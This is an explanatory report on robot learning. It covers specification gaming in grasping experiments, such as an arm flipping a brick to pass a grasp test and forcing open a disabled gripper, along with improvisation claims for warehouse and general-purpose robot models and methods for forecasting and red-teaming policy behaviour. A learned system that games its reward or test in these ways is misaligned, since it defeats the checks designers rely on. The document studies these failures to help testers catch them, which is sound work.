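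A policy that trains inside a world model earns reward for imagined successes. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language-action models this way and tested them on the LIBERO tasks, using LIBERO's ordinary physics simulator as a stand-in for reality. The imagined success rate could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. Updating the world model with recordings of the partly trained policy brought the two rates closer together.

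The source of those recordings mattered more than their number. With 1,500 recordings of the original policy, final success averaged 75.8% on two groups of tasks. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the same policy raised it to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 of the partly trained policy instead raised it to 82.5%. Jiang and colleagues also started many imagined attempts just before the point where the policy usually failed, which gave errors less time to build up and added about 3 points. On one physical arm, training in the flawed world model still raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0%.

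### The gripper that was supposed to stay shut

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and others, describes an experiment in which Ecarlat and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The algorithm makes random changes to controllers and keeps the useful ones. In a follow-up, the researchers disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily.

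The algorithm found a way to grasp the box. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, then swept the closed gripper across the table so fast that the box forced the fingers apart and stuck between them. The arm could then carry the box again.

The collection lists this case among exploits of faulty simulators and hardware, and has a separate category for legitimate solutions. The right label depends on whether a physical gripper with the same defect would also give way, a detail missing from the anecdote. If it would, this is an overlooked method that could be useful for a robot with a broken gripper. If the simulated fingers opened too easily, it is a simulator error. In either case, the behaviour interfered with an experiment about what an arm can do without grasping.

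The collection recounts how Moriarty and Miikkulainen trained a simulated arm in 1996 to reach a point in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, training took five times as long. They watched the arm to find out why and saw it swing its elbow slowly away from the target, then whip it back so that the whole robot turned. A bug had disabled the main motor, and the whipping was a reasonable way to compensate.

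In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna and her co-authors concede that inventions and exploits lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate them. Pushcut, in which a robot pushed a can instead of lifting it, is hard to classify for this reason. A designer could settle such cases in advance by writing down whether the object has to leave the table.

### What a collection of cases can prove

A case report shows that a behaviour is possible with a certain robot and reward, but not how common it is. DeepMind's post drew on about 60 examples from across AI, with no record of how many training runs produced nothing odd. Popov and colleagues trained ten simulated arms for each setting they tested, but their account of the flipped brick doesn't include how many of the ten did it.

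People are also more likely to pass on entertaining cases, such as an arm that flips a brick, so collections probably contain too many of them. But *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* notes that researchers often treat surprises as obstacles, fix them and never publish them, so many dull cases are missing. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody can say which is larger.

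The drawer experiment does report the number of trials, so it gives rates, but these were measured in a scene that the researchers chose. A robot that opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials when a second drawer was partly open might do so far less often in a tidy kitchen.

A checklist of possible behaviours is useful even without knowing how often each one occurs. If a behaviour is possible and would have serious consequences, an easy check for it is worth making. The same patterns also recur under quite different training methods. In 2017 a flipped brick passed a grasp test, and in 2026 the shoved pot that Deng and colleagues studied passed a placement test. Neither test measured how the object got into position.

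This is a good reason to keep a checklist, but a checklist alone isn't enough because it contains only behaviours that somebody noticed. A robot that squeezes everything slightly too hard looks fine on video, so it would probably never have been included in a collection.

### A checklist

In several of the checks below, a person reviews attempts that a judge has passed. A random sample of 50 passed attempts is a reasonable start. If one in ten passed attempts is actually a failure, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one.

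| Question | Case behind it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Can the object pass the test without the intended grasp or lift? | Flipped brick | Work out the reward by hand for an object that is flipped, tilted, pushed or dropped |
| Would finishing the task end a reward that the robot already receives? | Brick held and never stacked | Compare the total reward for stopping at each stage |
| Can the judge see depth and contact? | Gripper in front of the camera | Add a second camera view or a force reading |
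| How does the judge score the right action on the wrong object? | Wrong drawer | Compare average scores by outcome before training |
| Does the judge pass near misses? | Corn beside the pot | Review a sample of passed attempts, including any recordings kept for imitation |
| Does the grasp depend on simulated friction or on fingers inside the object? | Many-fingered hands | Vary the friction, and measure penetration while the trained policy runs |
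| Can the learned simulator show a failure? | Milk carton | Give it the movements from recorded failures, and keep comparing imagined with real success |
| Is a disabled part really unable to move? | Gripper forced open | Push on it, in the simulator and on the robot |
| Which methods would be unacceptable even if they worked? | Pushcut | Write them down before training, and watch for them in videos of successes |

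## What companies report from warehouses and general-purpose robot models

Learned picking robots have worked in warehouses since at least 2019, so the companies that sell and run them have seen far more grasps than any laboratory, but they publish little about them. A typical announcement contains a success rate, a few videos and a customer testimonial.

### Transparent bags and a jet of air

Covariant, a start-up that the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel founded with several students in 2017, was among the first to sell such robots. One of them picked electrical parts near Berlin for a supplier called Obeta. *A Warehouse Robot Learns to Sort Out the Tricky Stuff* (Satariano and Metz, 2020) describes an arm with three suction cups that handled more than 10,000 different items. Covariant put the robot's accuracy above 99%.

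Customers had tested the technology before buying it. Knapp, the Austrian company that installed the robot, sent Covariant a harder list of items every week for eight weeks, including transparent boxes and socks. Covariant sent back videos of perfect picks, as MIT Technology Review reported in 2020. A supplier that films its own test can leave out failed attempts, but Knapp also tried the robot itself for three or four months, according to The Verge's *AI-powered robot pickers will be the next big work revolution in warehouses*. The robot maker ABB ran a contest for 20 companies, and only Covariant's system could pick everything. These tests are much better evidence than a promotional video. As far as the reports show, however, the customers judged only whether the robot moved each item quickly and reliably, and did not consider its method.

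The 99% also leaves out the items the robots never touched. Knapp's robots could pick 10–15% of Obeta's range before they used Covariant's software and about 95% afterwards. People still picked the remaining 5% by hand. These were particularly fragile items such as glasses, so the robots had few chances to break anything.

The oddest action in these reports was by a robot at Covariant's office, which reversed its airflow to blow a bag away from the wall of a bin, making the bag easier to reach. A reporter from MIT Technology Review saw this while watching three robots for an hour, but doesn't say whether the robot had learned it or an engineer had programmed it. A similar action might have helped the programmed picker at Mercedes-Benz, which left parts lying against the side walls.

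The rest of the evidence doesn't settle whether the robots learned to blow or were programmed to. Somebody must have made reversed airflow available to the software, but suction grippers often have this function because a puff of air helps to release an object. According to *Packing robots get a grip*, Covariant's engineers demonstrated movements in virtual reality, improved them by reinforcement learning in simulation and then transferred them to physical robots. Blowing would have been hard to learn that way, since the team behind the bag-opening robot found its own simulation of air too crude for bags. Covariant's robots also learned by physical trial and error, so they might have learned to blow then, but a programmed routine seems at least as likely. Wired's *AI Helps Warehouse Robots Pick Up New Tricks* (2020) notes that Covariant kept some technical details secret for competitive reasons,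 which made it hard to judge how much the system relied on advanced AI.

### Two habits without a source

People sometimes say that warehouse robots have also learned to aim for the centre of transparent packages and to drop an object repeatedly until it lands in a better position. Neither claim seems to have a first-hand source. Neither habit appears in the four reports from 2020 or in *A new generation of AI-powered robots is taking over warehouses* (2021). Wired mentions transparent bags, but only because Knapp's Peter Puchwein was impressed that the robots could grasp products inside them. The earlier calculations show that a robot rewarded for results could benefit from either habit, so both are useful illustrations, but they aren't evidence of what any warehouse robot has done.

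Google's grasping robots did something similar in 2016. 9to5Google quotes the researchers as observing that the arms picked up tissues and sponges by putting one finger into the middle and the other at the side. The robots also learned to adjust an object's position before picking it up. However, the finger placement has little to do with suction or clear plastic, because it involved two-finger grippers and soft objects.

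Aiming for the centre would be expected of a suction robot. MIT Technology Review's *Self-taught robot is ready to seize another warehouse job* (2016) explains that a robot may drop a box if it doesn't place its suction device at the centre. Engineers knew this years before Covariant's first installation and could have written it into the software.

Repeated dropping is less plausible in systems whose designers penalise drops, as Ambi Robotics does when it trains its parcel-sorting robots in simulation (Alcantara, *The Edge Episode 28*). *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier learned models mainly ranked grasps that hand-written rules had proposed. Warehouse robots that only rank grasps couldn't learn repeated dropping, because they have no way to choose a deliberate drop.

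### GEN-1 and the loose washer

General-purpose models have much more freedom, and their makers advertise improvisation as a strength. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced GEN-1, which it had pretrained on half a million hours of human physical activity recorded with wearable devices, and no robot data. For each task, Generalist then added about one hour of robot data and used reinforcement learning.

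| Task | Same kind of model without pretraining | GEN-0, the previous model | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist's headline figure is an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% for earlier models. Both figures match the averages for these three tasks, so they are probably a poor guide to performance on others. The company acknowledges that success rates on some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

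The announcement's text doesn't give the number of attempts behind the percentages, but it gives the length of several continuous runs, including 1,800 blocks packed, 200 boxes folded and 86 T-shirts folded "without intervention". This means that nobody had to step in. A robot that dropped a block and picked it up again would have kept its run going, so these counts don't show how often the robot regrasped. It also matters how the runs were selected, because a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would fold 200 boxes in a row in about one run out of seven.

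The improvised actions come from a task in which the robot sorts car parts into kits. If a washer gets knocked out of place in the gripper, the robot may put it down and grasp it again, bring in its other hand, or push the washer partway into a slot to change its grip, much as Zhou and Held's robot used a wall to turn a box. Generalist also mentions that the model shakes a bag to settle an object inside it and reaches for things that fall.

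These recoveries seem useful for handling washers, but in the announcement Generalist doesn't report how often the robot used each one or how often a recovery made things worse. Shaking a bag could break fragile contents such as eggs. The company acknowledges that emergent behaviours can be a strength but "also at times a liability", and that users have to define what a robot should not do. It gives no example of a liability, though one might help a prospective customer more than another hour of box folding.

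### A banana, a dustpan and a sheet of paper

Four months later, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration goes into the model's 30-second memory and does not change its weights. Success averaged 59% on 10 short tasks, and rose to 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) per task. This text also omits the number of attempts.

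In one experiment, people demonstrated how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot had a banana instead, it used the same sweeping method. When it had a dustpan, it used a different sequence of contacts, lifting the block with the dustpan and tipping it into the bowl. An engineer who had checked only that the sweeping motion was safe would not know whether the robot could safely lift the block and tip it out from above.

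In another experiment, a sheet of paper covered the bowl. The model had received only one training step on demonstrations without any paper, yet it could remove the sheet, put the block in the bowl and sometimes put the paper back on top. Some other models, trained on demonstrations of one block going into one bowl, went on to sort blocks by colour or category without being asked. Sorting is harmless on a laboratory table but would be a mistake in a warehouse if a customer had ordered a red block and a blue one in the same box.

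Generalist found that improvisation became stronger with fewer task-specific training steps. It thinks this is because a lightly trained model stays closer to its pretraining and so keeps a wider range of behaviour. This is plausible, since ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Customers who want the fastest setup must accept a lower success rate and probably the greatest chance of unexpected behaviour.

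The 30-second memory makes prediction harder in another way. Generalist placed two separate demonstrations in it, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out, and the model performed them as one continuous task. Between them, it moved its hands and regrasped the pouch in ways that neither demonstration contained, so someone who had approved both would not have seen those movements. What the robot did in the last half minute may also affect what it does next, so a test that always starts from a fresh scene could miss some of its behaviour.

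### An air fryer and an unfamiliar pair of arms

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model meant to produce new behaviour by recombining skills from different tasks. The company trained it on recordings from many robots, videos of people and attempts by earlier policies. Each recording had labels for what the robot was doing and how it was doing it, including speed and quality.

The π0.7 team asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the team had collected no demonstrations. After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The team later used those spoken instructions to train a second model that could give the steps automatically. The test is decent evidence that π0.7 can follow detailed instructions for an unfamiliar machine, but weaker evidence that it can work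 out the whole procedure alone.

The shirt-folding result is stronger. Physical Intelligence had recordings of a small two-armed robot folding laundry, but none of a pair of much larger industrial arms doing so. To the team's surprise, π0.7 could consistently fold shirts with the large arms, using a substantially different strategy that suited their size and position. Its success rate matched that of expert operators who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots but were also trying this task with the large arms for the first time. Videos of the small robot would therefore be a poor guide to where the large one's elbows go, which complicates deciding where to place it in a room.

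The training data for π0.7 include recordings made while separate models improved at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes through reinforcement learning. The company also included low-quality attempts and relied on labels to distinguish them from good ones. If one of the separate models had discovered an odd shortcut, π0.7 could have learned it by imitation, and nothing in π0.7's own training would show that a reward had produced it. The company reports no case of this happening.

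### Was it really absent from the training data?

An action is less surprising if the robot copied it from a recording. The companies' claims about improvisation therefore all depend on showing that the action was not in the training data, which is difficult when there are hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings.

| Action | How the company checked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 regrasps a loose washer | Its announcement describes no search | It calls the recoveries "well outside the training distribution" |
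| GEN-1.5 scoops with a dustpan | A text-based search for similar activities in 1,891,392 scenes | No dustpan used this way, "to the best of our knowledge" |
| π0.7 loads an air fryer | A long search through the recordings | Two home recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket, and related data from a public collection |
| π0.7 folds shirts with the large arms | It knew which tasks it had recorded on that robot | No laundry folding on that robot, but plenty on another |

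The shirt claim is the easiest to trust because it depends only on a record of which robot did what. It is also narrower, since the model's training data included many examples of shirts being folded.

For the dustpan, the result depends on how well the text describes each scene. If the 1.9 million scenes cover the half-million hours that Generalist reported in April, each scene lasts about 16 minutes on average. A description such as "cleaning the kitchen" could easily leave out someone scooping up a bottle cap and tipping it into a bin. Generalist did better with the task-specific data, because a person can watch all five minutes of recordings.

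A quick check of training data can miss relevant examples. Physical Intelligence found the air fryer recordings only "after a lot of searching". If it had stopped earlier, it might have mistakenly announced that its robot had never encountered an air fryer. The company says pretraining on web data probably contributed too. Still, the recordings look quite different from what the robot did, so recombination remains a reasonable explanation.

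Whether a robot copied an action or invented it may matter less for predicting behaviour than these debates suggest. If nobody has watched the recording, a copied action is as hard to foresee as an invented one. The origin matters more for prevention, because engineers who find the recording can remove or relabel it.

### What live use adds

Generalist and Physical Intelligence measured all the results above themselves. Work for a paying customer is a tougher test. In July 2026, Kahn reported in *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* that Nomagic, a warehouse robotics company based in Warsaw, had put a vision-language-action model to work at Brack.Alltron, a large Swiss online retailer. The model handles common situations in which the robot would otherwise get stuck and call a person. Nomagic says this roughly halved the interventions the robot caused.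 The model runs within Nomagic's older, programmed software, which catches errors and enforces safety.

The customer's founder, Roland Brack, said the robots could now run through nights and Sundays, which is useful confirmation that they don't need constant help. He also said they "truly understand their environment", but that isn't evidence of how they get an item unstuck.

Nomagic says that no company's model of this kind yet reaches a 99.9% success rate on its own with customers. The rate has to be that high because the robots work so fast. Ocado Intelligent Automation, which sells robots for grocery warehouses, says its picking arm can theoretically handle up to 630 items an hour. At that speed, a 99% success rate means about six failures an hour, and 99.9% means about one every hour and a half. Markus Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, told Kahn that the economics often collapse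 if a person has to step in even once an hour.

Robots that operate for a long time also encounter situations that no test list contains. Logistics Business' *Picking the Unpickable* mentions items that stick together, packaging that fails and labels in the wrong place. The Next Web's *The race to power Europe's warehouses with robots* (2024) gives the example of a pair of shorts that falls out of its packaging. Nomagic's robots make two million successful picks a month for the fashion retailer Zalando alone. Something that happens once in 100,000 picks would happen about 20 times a month there, while a laboratory that made 1,000 picks would have a 1% chance of seeing it. People are therefore more likely to discover a robot's unusual response to a rare event in the warehouse than in the laboratory.

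Nomagic counts an intervention when the robot gets stuck and needs a person, so the count falls whenever the robot finds any way to continue, including one that bends the box. In Weights & Biases' 2021 interview *Pieter Abbeel*, Abbeel says that the one pick in a thousand that goes wrong is usually a mistake, such as sending the wrong item, rather than a request for help. Such mistakes may be discovered only at a later station or after delivery. Halving the interventions is a real gain, but the published account omits the original intervention rate and the number of damaged and wrong items before and after the change.

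A second difficulty is that the robot keeps changing. Amazon retrained Robin, its package-sorting arm, every few days and hoped to release several updates a week, as Wessling (2022) reports in *How Amazon trained its robot Robin to sort packages*. At that pace, a year of safe operation would cover perhaps a hundred versions. An unusual behaviour could appear in one version and disappear in the next before anyone recorded it.

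People's corrections can become training data too. According to TechInformed, engineers often fix the mistakes of Ocado's robots by remote control because the robots usually can't fix them themselves. Ocado also trains its picking arm to copy how people pick the more complex items. A technique that a robot seems to have found by itself may have come from a person, as in the invented case of the operator who slid sponges against the wall.

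### Damage and injuries

None of these accounts links an injury or a damaged product to an action that a robot improvised, but warehouses keep people and fragile things away from the robots. Obeta's robot worked behind protective glass. Nomagic's co-founder Tristan d'Orgeval said in 2024 that the company's robots had never been involved in a safety incident, and The Next Web adds that they operate in cages that nobody can enter. A clean record under those conditions is mostly evidence that cages prevent accidents, and a family can't infer much from it about a robot that reaches for falling objects in their kitchen.

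Serious accidents have happened in automated warehouses for reasons unrelated to learned grasping. In 2019, for example, a fire destroyed an Ocado warehouse and cost the company around £100 million. Mogg, writing for Digital Trends, traces the fire to a fault that occurred while a robot was charging. The robot was one of the wheeled machines that carry groceries around the warehouse.

Smaller damage would be harder to trace. A crushed carton could result from a bad grasp, a rough conveyor or a successful pick in which the robot pushed the carton into a corner. To tell these apart, an operator would need video of the pick and the robot's commands from the same few seconds, and would have to keep both for picks the system had counted as successes.

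## How well tests before deployment forecast behaviour

The simplest way to test a robot is to have it do the job many times and count how often it succeeds. Physical trials are slow because someone has to watch the robot and put the objects back. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most research studies base their success rates on only 20 to 40 trials. That is enough to distinguish a policy that usually works from one that usually fails, but it reveals very little about behaviour that appears once in several hundred attempts.

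### What clean trials rule out

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it never occurs in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$.

If a robot makes 300 test picks without tipping over a bottle, its true tipping rate could still be as high as about 1% per pick, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, 300 picks would include no tipped bottles about 5% of the time. If the true rate is one in a thousand, this would happen about 74% of the time, because $0.999^{300}\approx 0.74$.

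| Trials without the behaviour | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A warehouse robot that makes 600 picks an hour completes 3,000 in five hours, while a laboratory that takes a minute per trial would need 50 hours. Seeing a behaviour once in testing gives only a rough estimate of how often it happens. One tipped bottle in 300 trials is consistent with any true rate from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54.

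Forecasting from test results assumes that the test scenes have the same mix of conditions as the scenes in use. Suppose a robot tips a bottle in one attempt out of ten when the bottle leans against the wall of the bin, and never otherwise. If bottles lean in 1% of the test scenes, the robot will tip one bottle in 1,000 attempts, and 300 trials will probably miss the problem. If bottles lean in 20% of a customer's scenes, the robot will tip one in 50, or 12 an hour at 600 attempts an hour. Running more trials with the same mix of test scenes would give a more precise estimate of the 1-in-1,000 rate, but not a better estimate of the customer's rate.

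It is also hard to guess which differences matter. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained a grasping policy on more than 3,000 demonstrations, and it succeeded about 65% of the time. When they changed the height of the table, its success rate fell to about 10%, but a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

The count also applies only to the policy that was tested. In the simulated can task that Deng and colleagues studied, the policy from one training run shoved the pot ten times as often as the policy from another run with identical settings, so a retrained policy needs new trials.

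### Adding simulated trials

Badithela and colleagues use a simulator to get more out of each physical trial. They draw a set of scenes, simulate all of them, and have the physical robot attempt a random few. The scenes with both results show how far off the simulator is, and that difference corrects the simulated average:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-f_i\right)$$

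Here $f_i$ is the simulated score in scene $i$, $Y_i$ the physical score, $n$ the number of scenes with both, and $N$ the number with a simulated score only. Suppose the simulator gives 80% success over 1,000 simulation-only scenes. In 60 other scenes, which the physical robot also attempted, the simulator gave 82% and the robot succeeded in 70%. The estimate is then 80 − (82 − 70) = 68%. A poor simulator doesn't bias the estimate, but it doesn't make the estimate more certain either.

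The team tried this with about 120 physical objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and more than 2,100 additional simulated ones. The benefit depended on the Pearson correlation between the simulated and physical scores, which is 1 if they rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation was 0.72, and the method reached the same certainty with about a quarter fewer physical trials. For the more general model π0, the correlation was 0.59, and the method needed about a fifth fewer trials.

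Dropping the hardest of π0's four starting positions from the test reduced the correlation to −0.05 and eliminated the saving. The simulator could distinguish the hard position from the easy ones, but it couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy ones. So a respectable correlation may come mostly from one obvious difference within the test set.

Badithela and colleagues forecast a robot's average score rather than the method it will use. Their scale for physical trials gives 0 for no grasp, 0.25 if the object slips, 0.5 for a grasp, 0.75 for a grasp followed by a failed release, and 1 for the whole task. The scale records slips, but the average doesn't show how often they happened. An average of 0.5 could come from a robot that always lifts the object and never places it, or from one that completes the task half the time and misses the object the other half.

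The formula accepts any score between 0 and 1, so a tester could forecast drops instead by scoring every attempt with a drop as 1. But rare events provide little data. If drops occur in 0.4% of 20,000 simulated picks, and the 300 shared scenes contain three physical drops and one simulated drop, the estimate is about 1.1%. More than half of that estimate depends on those four drops.

In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues try to make the simulator resemble a particular room. Someone films the scene for a few minutes and software builds a three-dimensional copy, with less than 20 minutes of human work in total. They compared five vision-language-action models in six such scenes, using 600 physical attempts and more than 93,000 simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and physical scores averaged 0.83. On LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, nearly all five models scored between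 90% and 95%, although their performance on the physical robot ranged from poor to good.

With only five models, a standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.83 runs from −0.2 to 0.99. The correlation was at least 0.81 in every scene, which makes a fluke less likely, but every scene tested the same five models.

A simulator may rank policies correctly without predicting the method a robot will use. This simulator ranked the models poorly at first, so the team gave each one another 1,000 training steps on a mixture that included about 350 simulated demonstrations. The simulator therefore tests an altered copy of each policy, which may rank correctly even if the extra training has added or removed an unusual behaviour. When Jain and colleagues varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the controller settings by up to 10%, the correlation stayed at 0.76 or higher, but every model's success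 fell. Friction and mass also affect whether a pushed bottle slides or topples, so a ranking that holds despite errors in them does little to predict toppling.

### Testing in generated video

The learned simulators described earlier can also test a finished policy. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) adapts Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 for this purpose. A test begins with one image from each of the robot's four cameras. The policy plans its next movements from these images, Veo generates what the cameras would show if the robot made them, and the policy plans again from the generated images. After eight seconds of video, a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

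The team compared eight checkpoints, which are versions of a policy saved during development, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The study included more than 1,600 physical trials, counting those in the altered scenes described below. Veo ranked the checkpoints accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. Correlation does not measure such errors. For example, if three policies succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time and the forecasts are 45%, 35% and 25%, the correlation is 1 even though the forecasts are too low by an average of 35 percentage points.

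To forecast performance in unfamiliar conditions, the team used an image editor to change the first frame, then physically recreated the edited scenes. For the strongest checkpoint, Veo correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would affect performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object most. The correlation between predicted and real performance was 0.86. Another measure finds, for each condition, the largest real performance gap between it and any condition the forecast misranked against it. These gaps averaged 6 percentage points.

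Generated video also shows how an attempt fails. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object. In scenes designed to be risky, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team recreated the last two scenes with physical props and saw the same behaviour. This is good evidence that generated video can reveal a real hazard, but a handful of examples can't show how many generated hazards would be false alarms or how many real ones Veo would miss. An eight-second test would also miss behaviour that appears only after repeated attempts.

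In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) came closer to forecasting how a policy will behave. Their video model trained on human demonstrations predicted success too often, as such models usually do. So they let a robot play with objects for 30 hours and trained a model on the slips and collisions that resulted. They then tested 18 policies, each in 20 physical attempts and 50 generated by the model, and people labelled how the attempts failed. For several representative policies, the predicted mixture of failures broadly matched the real one. The physical samples were small, however, so a failure that occurred in 2 of 20 attempts could have a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

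Studies from October 2026 report closer agreement on success. *ProWorld* (2026) adds failures from a conventional simulator to the training data to reduce the same bias. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies in 90 matched sessions each.

| Study | What it compared | Correlation with physical success | Source of the movements in the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | One policy in several kinds of scene | 0.86 | The policy, reacting to the video |
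| Yin, Mei and colleagues | 18 policies | 0.88 | The policy, reacting to the video |
| *ProWorld* | Three policies on four tasks | 0.95 | The policy, reacting to the video |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies | 0.98 | A record of what the policy did in each session |

The highest figure is the least relevant to unexpected behaviour. If the video model receives the whole sequence of movements in advance, it has to predict only their effect on the objects, not which method the robot will choose. *DreamTrue*, which has a similar design, cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a physical robot.

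An average can also hide errors that differ from task to task. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that success rates in generated videos were too high for some tasks and too low for others, so no single correction would fix them. Automatic scoring adds further errors. *WorldGym* uses a vision-language model to score the generated attempts, and *RoboWorld* (2026) found that such a model tended to score more leniently than people and sometimes gave high marks to videos in which hardly anything had moved.

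*PiL-World* (2026) suggests a more direct check, measuring how far each video gets before its first obvious error. For grasping, I would also note whether the error comes before or after the fingers touch the object.

A simulator with a good record on familiar policies may still be wrong about a strange one. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. An unexpected solution is quite likely to do one of these. Jain and colleagues had a more ordinary problem with Ctrl-World, a publicly available video model, which often generated impossible events when the robot touched something and ranked the policies wrongly.

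### Looking for trouble on purpose

Ordinary trials mostly show ordinary behaviour. Testers therefore also search for conditions in which a policy goes wrong, which they call red teaming.

Majumdar and colleagues search without moving a robot at all. They take camera images from the start of normal attempts and use an image editor to change one thing, such as the lighting. Software then measures how far each edited image lies from the training images, using the policy's own internal representation of what it sees. It flags an image as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold, and the forecast is simply

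$$\text{predicted success}=1-\text{share of images flagged}$$

The researchers set the threshold so that the share of images flagged under normal conditions equals the policy's failure rate under those conditions. If a policy normally fails 35% of the time, the threshold flags 35% of its normal images. If that threshold then flags 90% of the images with a different table height, the forecast success rate at that height is 10%.

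The team checked the forecasts for two policies under twelve changes, using more than 500 physical trials. The rank correlation was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points respectively. Some of that error comes from the physical results, because a success rate measured over 20 trials is uncertain by about 11 points. The forecasts were still useful for choosing where to collect more data. When the team collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest forecast success rates, success there rose two- to sevenfold.

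This method uses the first image to predict only whether the robot will succeed, not what it will do. It also can't account for anything the image doesn't show, such as whether a can is full or empty when both look the same.

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for side effects instead. It runs a policy in simulation, records where the gripper travels, closes or shakes, and puts a hazard there, such as a knife or a fragile object. If nothing bad happens, it moves the hazard closer to the gripper's path and tries again, up to ten times. Every scene still leaves the robot a safe way to do its task.

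Across six models, the accident being tested for happened in 65% to 95.5% of attempts. The most accident-prone model, π0.5, also completed its task in 62% of attempts, so at least 57% of its attempts must have both succeeded and caused the accident. A test that scored only success would have counted those attempts as good results. More capable models also had more accidents, since a robot that reliably reaches for an object will also hit whatever stands in the way. OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of ordinary scenes and had the accident in 65% of hazardous ones. For its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 97.1% and 90.5%.

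The problem also occurred on physical arms. When a knife lay on the target or cups stood in the path, the robot grabbed the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. These figures can't be read as accident rates for a real kitchen, because the researchers put the hazards in the worst places they could find. Estimating an accident rate would also require knowing how often a knife lies in such a place.

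Scenes that the software had adjusted for OpenVLA caused the accident in 65% of π0.5's attempts without further changes. A company could therefore keep a collection of hard scenes and test each new version of its policy on them.

A third kind of search alters a benchmark that policies already pass. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect memorised responses to the training scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes the scenes in seven ways. According to *See What Matters* (2026), these cover 21 finer adjustments and five levels of difficulty. A newer policy from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) shows that results had improved by May 2026.

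| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | The May 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% | 66.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| Layout of objects | 28.5% | 74.2% | 82.1% |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on the unaltered tasks but lost about two-thirds of its successes when the starting pose changed, a drop that the original score did not predict. Each scene's difficulty level depends on how many of four chosen models solved it, so a fifth model could still fail a scene rated easy.

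Success doesn't always fall steadily as a change gets bigger. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests three strengths of each change. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, moving the camera lowered success from 63% to 46% and then 29%. With distracting objects, success rose from 72% at the mildest level to 81.5% at the strongest. An engineer who tests only the two ends of a range can't assume that success in the middle lies between those two results.

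These benchmarks score success alone, so like the placement test in the can task, they can't tell a push from a lift.

### Recording how the robot did it

A tester can learn much more from the same trials by recording the method and side effects of every attempt. The checklist of past faults is a good source of first labels.

| What to record | How to measure it | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
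| Strategy | A person or program notes the order of events in the video | "Push, then grasp" if the object moves more than 2 cm before the fingers close on it |
| Force | A sensor in the wrist, or the current in the motors | Peak force above what the object can stand |
| Drops | Object height from the camera, with the gripper's opening | Object leaves the fingers more than 5 cm above the surface below |
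| Contact with neighbours | Photographs before and after | Any other object moves more than 5 cm or falls over |

Two people should label the first 50 attempts separately. If they often disagree about what counts as a push, the labelling rule needs rewriting before anyone counts pushes.

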